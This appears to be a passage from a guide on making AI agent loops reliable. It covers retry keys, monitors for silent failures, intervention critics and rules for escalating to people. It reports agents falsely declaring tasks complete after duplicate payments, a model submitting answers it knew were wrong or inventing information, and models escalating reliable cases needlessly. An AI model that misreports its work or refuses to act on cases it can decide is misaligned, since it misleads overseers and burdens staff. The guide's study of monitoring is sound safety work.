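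The harness should therefore create the key before the first request, store it and attach it to every retry, so that the model can't choose a different one. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and Lu, GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also included an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the same invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string". The key should identify the refund request, as in the nightly refund loop, because a key based only on the customer and amount could block a second legitimate refund of $40. Services may also delete keys after a period such as 24 hours, and a later retry with the old key could then issue a duplicate refund.

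Mansoor and colleagues use a wrapper, which is code that sits between the agent and the tool. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the request had its intended effect. It stops if the effect is there and otherwise repeats the request with the same key.

Developers also need to check for retries below the agent loop. Many software libraries automatically repeat a timed-out request without notifying the model. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so a company has to check its ledger for double payments.

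## Whether monitoring catches silent failures in time

When an agent pays a customer twice and reports the task as complete, nothing inside the loop detects the error, so something outside it has to. A monitor is a process that watches runs and raises an alarm without doing the task itself. It can watch how a run behaves, what the run changed, or whether an expected signal arrived. What it watches determines which failures it can catch and how late it catches them.

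### Process, outcome and absence

Process monitoring counts errors, measures response times and flags repeated calls. It works while the agent is running and needs no knowledge of the task. It would detect a crashed refund tool or a loop that repeated the same question 1,966 times. It would have missed the half-read revenue table, because the tool responded promptly and without an error on the first call.

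Outcome monitoring compares the agent's claims with the records. For refunds, a program could run every hour, collect each message in which the agent confirmed a refund, and look for the payment in the ledger. A confirmation with no payment is a false success. The program should also trace each payment in the ledger back to a confirmation, because checking only that a payment exists would miss a duplicate. A person can read a sample of finished work to check what the records don't show, such as whether a reply explained the refund policy correctly.

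Neither method finds a job that never ran, since there is no run to examine. An absence alarm catches this case because it goes off unless a signal arrives before a deadline. If the nightly refund loop must end by 5 a.m., a separate program can alert staff at 5:15 when it has received no terminal state. In Wu's system, such an alarm could have reduced the 60 days without a backup to about one.

An absence alarm has to check for a result, such as a new file on the external disk. A message that the backup job had started would have arrived every night, even when no new file was written. The alarm also treats empty output as a failure, although Wu's diagnosis recorded it as normal. It should run on a different machine, because whatever stops the job may stop the alarm too. It can't check whether content is accurate, so it would have missed the false news digest, which arrived on schedule.

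### Replaying runs to find where they failed

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well monitors find failures that raise no exception. Their collection, SILENT-Bench, uses the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In the main set, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B served a customer played by another open model. The final state of the database determined success, and 64 of the 660 runs succeeded.

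A program checked each of the 596 failures for a decisive step, the point after which the task could no longer succeed. It first applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. Then, for each point in the agent's run, it tested whether the correct actions could still bring the database from its current state to the target. Suppose a customer wants to change a flight and the agent cancels the booking instead. If the correct actions no longer work on a cancelled booking, the cancellation is the decisive step. If the agent only transfers the customer to staff, the correct actions still work and the run has no decisive step.

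In only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) did a damaging change put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped with the goal still within reach, so an alarm after the run may be early enough for somebody to do the task. For the 66, the alarm would have had to come before the damaging change.

The share varies too much to serve as a general estimate. In this set it was 2.3% for retail and 36.4% for airline, but it was 87.4% among 199 failed runs by GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of tau2-bench. Naagarajan and Streif also call any failure without an error "silent", and many of their runs are not false successes because the agent openly hands the customer to staff at the end.

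Some monitors also try to identify the step where a run went wrong. When a run had no decisive step, the benchmark treated the step where the agent gave up, usually the last one, as the correct answer. On one set of retail runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time. A high score on this task is therefore little evidence that a monitor can locate failures unless it beats that rule.

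### A monitor that learns only from successes

A company rarely has many labelled failures from which to train a detector. Naagarajan and Streif therefore calibrated theirs on successful runs alone. It reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Just before each action, the monitor records 4,096 of them. From the successful runs, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of each number, then scores a new step by its distance from normal:

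step score = √(average of [(activation − mean) / standard deviation]²)

A step with only two numbers, one 3 standard deviations from its mean and the other 1, would score √((9 + 1) / 2), or about 2.2. A run gets the score of its most unusual step. The user sets the threshold by choosing what share of successful runs the monitor may flag. When Naagarajan and Streif scored a successful run, they left that run out of the reference.

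They compared this score with simpler signals on the 660 runs:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from normal | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text's meaning from normal | 0.551 |
| A model judge reading the transcript | 0.433 |

Counting steps takes almost no compute and performs fairly close to using the activations. Their margins of error overlap, and the planned significance tests compared activations with transcript length and text, but not with the step count. Part of the activations' advantage also comes from length, since their AUROC fell to 0.679 after an adjustment for it. On a separate selection of runs in which no tool returned an error, which comes closest to failure with no outward sign, the AUROC was 0.624.

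The loop detector's check for repeated calls was little help in detecting failures because an agent that gives up early has no reason to repeat itself. The check flagged 27.2% of failed runs and 14.1% of successful ones. The judge did no better than guessing, perhaps because a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to staff as a failed one.

The reference runs can include some failures. In an earlier set of 165 runs, raising the share of failures in the reference to 30% hardly changed the AUROC. This helps a company whose "successful" runs may include silent failures it hasn't found. But reading a model's activations requires running its weights, so a company using a closed model has to work from text, as Advani's word-frequency classifiers did after training on labelled failures.

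### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are uncommon. In Advani's tau2-bench data, about 62 runs in 1,000 were false successes. Suppose a detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs:

real alarms = 0.60 × 62 ≈ 37

false alarms = 0.10 × 938 ≈ 94

Staff receive about 131 alarms, of which 28% are real, and 25 false successes pass unnoticed. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were false successes, the same detector would raise 105 alarms, of which 6 would be real.

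Naagarajan and Streif make a similar calculation for a monitor that combined activations, text and tool errors. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 63% of failures in the 165-run set. A quarter of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs fail, and 6% would be real if 1% fail. Halving the false alarm rate would raise these shares to 38% and 10%, and the monitor would still catch 58% of failures. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

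Ranking runs can greatly reduce the reading needed to find false successes. In the example with 62 false successes, the 131 flagged runs contain 37 of them, while 131 runs chosen at random would contain about 8. Reading the flagged runs takes about 11 hours at five minutes each.

A program could also check each alarm against the ledger, so that staff only read the confirmed ones. If that check takes little work, the company should run it on all 1,000 runs, which would also find the 25 that the detector misses. Detecting suspicious behaviour is most useful where checking the outcome takes a lot of work, for example when somebody has to read a long report.

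### How many finished runs to sample

Random checks need no detector. If a fault affects a share f of runs and a reviewer checks n of them at random:

chance of meeting the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 6% of runs, checking 49 randomly chosen runs gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁴⁹) of catching it at least once. If it occurs in 1% of runs, the same chance requires 299 checks. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of runs with the fault. The total number of runs hardly matters, so 49 checks are enough for 1,000 runs or 100,000. If the reviewer notices the fault only half the time, a fault in 6% of runs requires 99 checks instead of 49.

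The calculation gives the chance of learning that a fault exists. The company still has to find and repair the affected runs, most of which will be outside the sample.

The the faster staff check refunds, the sooner the company is likely to learn of the fault. Suppose an agent issues 400 refunds a day and 6% are wrong. Staff who check 7 a day take a week to check 49, and by then the agent has made about 168 wrong refunds. If they check 49 on the first day, it has made about 24. It therefore makes sense to check a large sample after any change to the model, the prompt or a tool, and a smaller one once the results have stayed good.

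The sample should include runs that raised no alarm, because staff who read only the alarms would never learn about a kind of failure that the detector can't detect. Wu's weekly reading serves this purpose, since a person noticed most of the failures there. In the example above, the 869 unflagged runs contain 25 false successes, and about 104 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can't protect against a rare disaster, because the first case may do all the damage before anyone checks it.

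### Recognising a bad run before it ends

An alarm during the run could prevent damage or save the cost of finishing. Several published predictors have AUROC scores of 0.85 to 0.94, which appear high enough to justify an alarm, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs.

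In one example, the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run itself, and gives each run its task's failure rate, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Its AUROC within either task is 0.5, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score. A monitor that decides whether to interrupt the current run needs to distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task.

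Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made that comparison on collections with repeated attempts. Early in a run, the monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task. Scores rose as runs went on, reaching 0.598 after ten turns for a group of older Llama models. They were also lower for more capable agents. Among 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so monitors tested on weak agents may work less well on stronger ones.

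Replays of recorded runs showed how accurate a monitor would have to be to save tokens. With a fixed token budget, stopping bad runs after five turns and using the saved tokens for other attempts solved more tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84. With half the budget, the threshold rose to 0.93. Using difficulty estimates to choose which tasks to attempt worked much better, solving 162 tasks in one test, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. The AUROC thresholds apply only to saving tokens, and a monitor that guards against a serious mistake could be worthwhile at a lower score.

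Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Problem difficulty, measured by how often 16 other models failed each problem, scored 0.92. Predictors based on the run itself scored about 0.62, and adding them to difficulty and the model's identity barely improved the prediction. These run-based predictors were fairly simple, so a more sophisticated one might predict more.

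Retrying after an alarm can help when a capable agent has had a bad run, but if the problem is beyond its ability, it is better to stop or ask somebody else. An alarm that goes off mostly on hard problems triggers retries where they are least likely to work. Shi and Assunção point to an earlier system in which restarting after such alarms raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

### When interrupting makes things worse

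Even when a monitor correctly predicts failure, the outcome still depends on how the agent responds to the interruption. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from each step whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. They let the critic intervene when it put the probability of failure above 0.6, up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. In one version, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the action stood and the agent received a warning that failure was likely.

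They tried both versions with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence. The table compares the success rate without a critic with the best of the four results. The benchmarks included HotPotQA's questions, ALFWorld's household tasks and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best result with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
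| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. GAIA had 30 tasks, so the smaller differences there are uncertain, but MiniMax-M2.1's losses are too large to be due to chance.

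Simple accounting explains the pattern. Let p be the share of N tasks that fail without intervention. Intervening rescues a share r of those and disrupts a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded:

runs rescued = N × p × r

runs disrupted = N × (1 − p) × d

Intervention raises the success rate only if it rescues more runs than it disrupts, so pr must exceed (1 − p)d. Rearranged, the condition is:

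p > d / (r + d)

Both r and d depend on the critic's accuracy and on how the agent responds to correction. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that, at 89%, so the formula correctly predicted a gain. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on a critic. Fifty tasks may be too few, though, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time provides only five or six successes per pass from which to estimate d.

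The condition is hard to meet for an agent that usually succeeds. Suppose the detector from the earlier example could raise its 131 alarms during the runs, 37 on bad runs and 94 on good ones. If interrupting repaired half of the bad runs and spoiled a fifth of the good ones, it would rescue about 19 runs and disrupt about 19.

On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course to answer correctly. After a rollback, it often abandoned the right answer and began an unnecessary search. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with the critic at the usual threshold and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random, so most of the damage came from interrupting the agent at all. Even perfect knowledge of which runs would fail would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better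 result would have added 7 to 11, though that needs a perfect verifier.

These interventions were crude because they told the agent it would probably fail but gave it no new evidence about the mistake. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without a critic. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The team did not test a monitor that supplies a correct value from the database or holds a single payment. The 0.94 may also partly reflect task difficulty, since it comes from only 21 test tasks.

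The condition also counts every failure as equally harmful. If an undetected failure costs H and a disrupted run costs C, intervention pays when

p × r × H > (1 − p) × d × C

With the r and d from the ALFWorld pilot, the threshold falls from 82% to about 4.5% if H is 100 times C. It may therefore be worth interrupting an agent that transfers money in cases where it would not be worth interrupting one that answers questions.

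### The case for real-time detection

The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, made a case along these lines in September 2025. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated systems that track an agent as it acts, flag anomalies, and either halt it or alert a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on three factors:

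- The stakes are how serious a failure could be. Handling medical or financial data ranks high and summarising text ranks low.
- Reversibility is how easily somebody can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to take back.
- Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memory between sessions.

The Partnership recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks across several steps. It reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to examine.

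The Partnership acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give figures for the cost and for the strain on operators. Srikumar also co-wrote the Partnership's report. They cite a survey figure of 71% burnout among staff in cybersecurity operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day. They also note that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, at one point added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

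The same arrangement may save less on silent failures, because it relies on the light check to flag most of the bad cases. The detector in the earlier example would let 25 of the 62 false successes through without a thorough check. Monitors may also have too few records to check. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report from the Partnership on AI, finds that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

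Some critics would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions cover only the failures somebody has predicted. That is a good reason to keep a monitor, but when a harm is easy to predict and impossible to undo, a restriction is safer than a detector that misses two failures in five. A refund agent could therefore have a hard limit on each payment, an hourly comparison of its claims with the ledger, and a daily sample of its messages to customers.

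## When to hand over to a person or a stronger model

A hard limit on payments stops a refund agent from paying out too much, but cases above the limit still need a decision, and the agent may have low confidence in its decisions on cases below it. Passing a decision or a task to a person or a stronger model is called escalation. Each escalation uses a person's time or extra computation, even when the agent would have been right, so the designer has to choose how low the agent's confidence must be before it escalates.

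### The escalation rule

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs 40, in any unit, and a review by a member of staff costs 5. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × 40 on average. The agent should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Rearranged, it should act alone only when

p > 1 − cost of a review / cost of an error

Here the threshold is 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%. If an error cost 10 instead of 40, the threshold would be 50%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that setting the threshold this way gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

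Even with the right rule, an overconfident agent can act on cases it should hand over. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them. It estimates that acting costs 0.05 × 40 = 2 per case, less than the 5 for a review, so it acts. The true cost of acting is 0.20 × 40 = 8 per case. An underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake. If it is right 95% of the time but reports 80%, it requests reviews that cost 5 each and save only 2.

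If a stronger model is also available, costs 0.5 per case and is right on 90% of the cases it receives, handing over to it costs an average of 0.5 + 0.10 × 40 = 4.5 per case. This is slightly less than handing over to a person, so the agent should try the model first.

The person can then review the cases the stronger model is unsure about. Suppose the stronger model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and 8 of those are among the 30 it marks as uncertain. The model calls cost 50, human review of the 30 uncertain cases costs 150, and the two remaining errors cost 80. The total is 280, or 2.8 per case, which is lower than for either the model or the person alone.

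All of these figures assume that the human reviewer is always right.

### How models choose between acting and escalating

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

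The prompt usually included a hint whose reliability was known, such as the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even very reliable predictions.

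The prompts gave no costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But switching models could greatly change the number of cases a company's staff receive, even with the same prompt.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on judging toxic comments. A company should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of case. Inferring confidence from escalation is indirect, since a model that escalates for reasons other than doubt would look underconfident.

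In the next test, an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the threshold at 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Change to the setup | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The prompt states the relative cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The model reasons for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

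Training worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases in every test, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

Without the hint, the model chose correctly in only about 84% of cases on the two retested sets of tasks, and in 48% to 68% when the penalty for an error was four times that for a review. It made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, then used it correctly in the arithmetic. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its accuracy.

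Estimating p is harder than the arithmetic, which ordinary code can do. A company can estimate p by grading past cases. If the agent reported 95% confidence on each of 200 refunds and staff find that 160 were right, the harness should treat a reported 95% as 80%.

### Noticing that information is missing

An agent may also need to escalate when a request leaves something out. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents notice such gaps. They planted three to five "blockers" in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A blocker is a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent needs and can't work out for itself. For example, one database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

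The agent could ask questions of a simulated helper, a language model that compared each question with the list of blockers. If the question targeted a blocker, the helper returned the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the helper accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asks about:

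Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises an agent that asks about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table compares the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask:

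| Model | Database: all supplied | Database: had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: all supplied | Software: had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

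The fall in solved tasks makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because missing one blocker is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If it found each of four blockers independently at that rate, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39.3% it solved.

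Most gaps became visible only after the agent had begun to work, so asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the task description and the helper, with no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

The agent did not always ask for help when it noticed a problem. According to a model judge, Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or invented information in 20 of its failed database runs. In 8 of those runs, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, although the helper was available.

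Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Scale Labs' ranking for the benchmark listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved within three attempts, because an older ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page matches the combined rates that Trinh and colleagues report. Some of the gain could come from training on the benchmark, since 200 of its 300 tasks are public. Every task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone over a request that was already complete.

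Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it had found. Leaving aside the final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The penalty accounts for the burden of interrupting a person, as the escalation rule also does.

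After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Each test used only 30 tasks and the same kind of simulated helper, which always knew the answer and replied immediately.

### Handing over partway through an answer

A stronger model can take over before the weaker one has finished, but most systems that combine models either choose one at the start or wait for a complete answer before switching. *FrugalGPT* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, introduced the second approach, called a model cascade, for language models. A cascade queries models in order of increasing cost and stops when a scoring program rates an answer as adequate. Because it scores only complete answers, the user pays in full for each one it rejects.

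Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats an earlier handover as a problem of optimal stopping, which concerns when to stop gathering evidence and act. As the weaker model writes, a program reads signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. From these it updates an estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. After each token, it compares two costs:

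- handing over now, which includes the price of the stronger model and the chance that it is wrong too
- paying for one more token, then making the best decision with the new evidence.

At the last token, no more evidence can arrive, so the program should hand over if the estimated chance of success is below

chance that the stronger model is right − cost of handing over / cost of an error

Before the answer is finished, waiting can be worthwhile because it brings better evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the stronger model was right 90% of the time, and the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and only 0.002 for another token. The final threshold for handing over was therefore 75%. Earlier in the answer, the threshold rose only from 2% to 8%, because the penalty for waiting was so small. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of tasks at the first token.

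The optimal rule got 96.0% of the simulated tasks right while handing over 40% of them, compared with 90.1% right when always using the stronger model. Shaikh warns against taking this as a real advantage, since the simulation gave the stronger model the same chance of success on every task, however hard.

The method depends on calibration. When 30% of the weaker model's failures produced the same signals as its successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more tasks needed help. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where finishing the answer and handing over cost the same, the expected extra cost is at most the cost of an error times the average amount by which the estimated chance of success is off. If the estimate is off by 10 percentage points on average and an error costs 40, the expected extra cost is at most 4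 per case.

Shaikh then tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, with a small Qwen coding model that could hand over to a larger one. Tests showed whether each solution was correct.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens generated, compared with the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after a complete answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |

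The program handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. The tokens it saved by abandoning bad answers offset those the larger model used. The improvement still took more computing, because the larger model has 7 billion parameters to the small one's 1.5 billion and needs more computing for each token.

The test also used one fixed threshold, chosen with knowledge of the results, instead of the optimal schedule. Early handovers relied on weak evidence, because the estimate's AUROC was 0.51 near the start of the answer, hardly better than guessing, and reached about 0.76 only by the end.

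### Errors that both models make

The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the smaller one had failed. Neither model solved the other 43, so even a perfect rule for handing over tasks could not have raised the share solved above 83.3%.

Whether to try a stronger model first depends on how well it does on the cases it receives, as with a retry by a different model. In the refund example, it was worth trying first because it was right on 90% of those cases. If it were right on only 85%, using it would cost 0.5 + 0.15 × 40 = 6.5 per case, and the agent should go straight to a person, which costs 5.

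A person who knows the customer or the policy may have information that neither the original model nor a stronger one received. For example, a stronger model can't define a "quick pit stop" if only the person who wrote the request knows what it means.

### What a handover should contain

Shaikh proposes giving the stronger model the first model's partial reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any evidence it found. A text handover works between models with different internal designs, but it can pass on the first model's mistakes. The programming experiment did not test this, because the larger model attempted each task from the original description. A cautious handover would label the first model's conclusions as unconfirmed and include the original request and tool results so that the stronger model can check them.

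A person needs something shorter. Suppose the refund agent reaches a request above its $200 limit. It could write:

"In request 2217, the customer asks for a $240 refund. The order arrived 34 days ago and the policy allows refunds within 30 days, but the courier recorded damage on delivery. No payment has been sent. Should I refund the $240, refuse, or ask for photographs? The customer expects an answer by noon tomorrow."

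The reviewer can decide from this message without reading the transcript. The line about payment matters most if an earlier request timed out, because without it the reviewer might pay the customer twice. Code should fill in that line from the ledger, since the agent's report could be a false success. The message should also link to the order and the courier's record.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard record for exchanges between agents and people. The record would show who assigned the task, what evidence the agent used, why it escalated, what the reviewer changed and the outcome. It would also distinguish an agent that declines to decide from one that has timed out or failed. The proposal is a draft from a company and does not test whether such records lead to better decisions. But an organisation that records why staff changed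 an agent's proposals can use those reasons to adjust its escalation threshold.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

People can get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users accept 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be safe.

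Hyrax, a software site, reports that people in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures don't include safe commands that the classifier blocked by mistake, and Anthropic was testing its own feature, which it later made the default.

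The escalation rule changes when reviewers miss errors. A review is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of a review

For the refund agent that is right 80% of the time, a review costing 5 per case is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 62.5% of the errors. With a reviewer who caught only 13.6%, the total would be 5 + 0.20 × 0.864 × 40, or about 11.9 per case, compared with 8 if the agent acted alone. Refunds may be easier to judge than commands, so the company should measure its own reviewers. It could add 20 refund proposals known to be wrong to the review queue, with payment disabled. If staff approve 8 of them, the catch rate is 60%, slightly below the 62.5% needed.

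Asking less often may help. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may read plans more carefully because plans come up rarely and affect more of the work. But they may also reject plans over taste, so the difference doesn't directly measure attention.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent may have needed to ask but didn't.

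The number of cases also matters, because 80 referred refunds at five minutes each take a reviewer six hours and 40 minutes. If staff have time for only half of them, they should start with the largest expected losses, which may not be the cases where the agent is least confident. A decision with a 15% chance of an error costing 200 has an expected loss of 30, while one with a 40% chance of an error costing 20 has an expected loss of 8. The rest can wait in the queue, since approving them unread would falsely record them as reviewed.

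### When nobody answers

An agent running overnight may ask a question that nobody reads until morning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can ask questions in Codex while continuing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it "proceeds with sensible assumptions where appropriate" but waits on decisions with serious consequences. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, but the division is sensible for any loop.

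Whether an agent should proceed depends on how hard it would be to undo a wrong guess. Suppose an agent building a report doesn't know which date format the user wants, and its best guess has a 70% chance of being right. Changing the format later would take 10 minutes, so guessing adds 3 minutes of work on average, while waiting for an answer might take eight hours. The agent should choose a format and record the assumption in its final message. If the agent is deciding whether to delete a customer's records, a 30% chance of error is far too high, and it should wait.

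The harness should enforce the wait, because an agent may misjudge which decisions are serious. The harness can hold the action, send a reminder after a set time and then try a second person. If nobody replies by the deadline, it should end that task as "blocked" and save the question with the work so far. Without a deadline, an agent can wait indefinitely, like the one that spent 81 turns waiting for a colleague's reply. The harness must never treat silence as approval, because an irreversible action could then go ahead while the reviewer is asleep.
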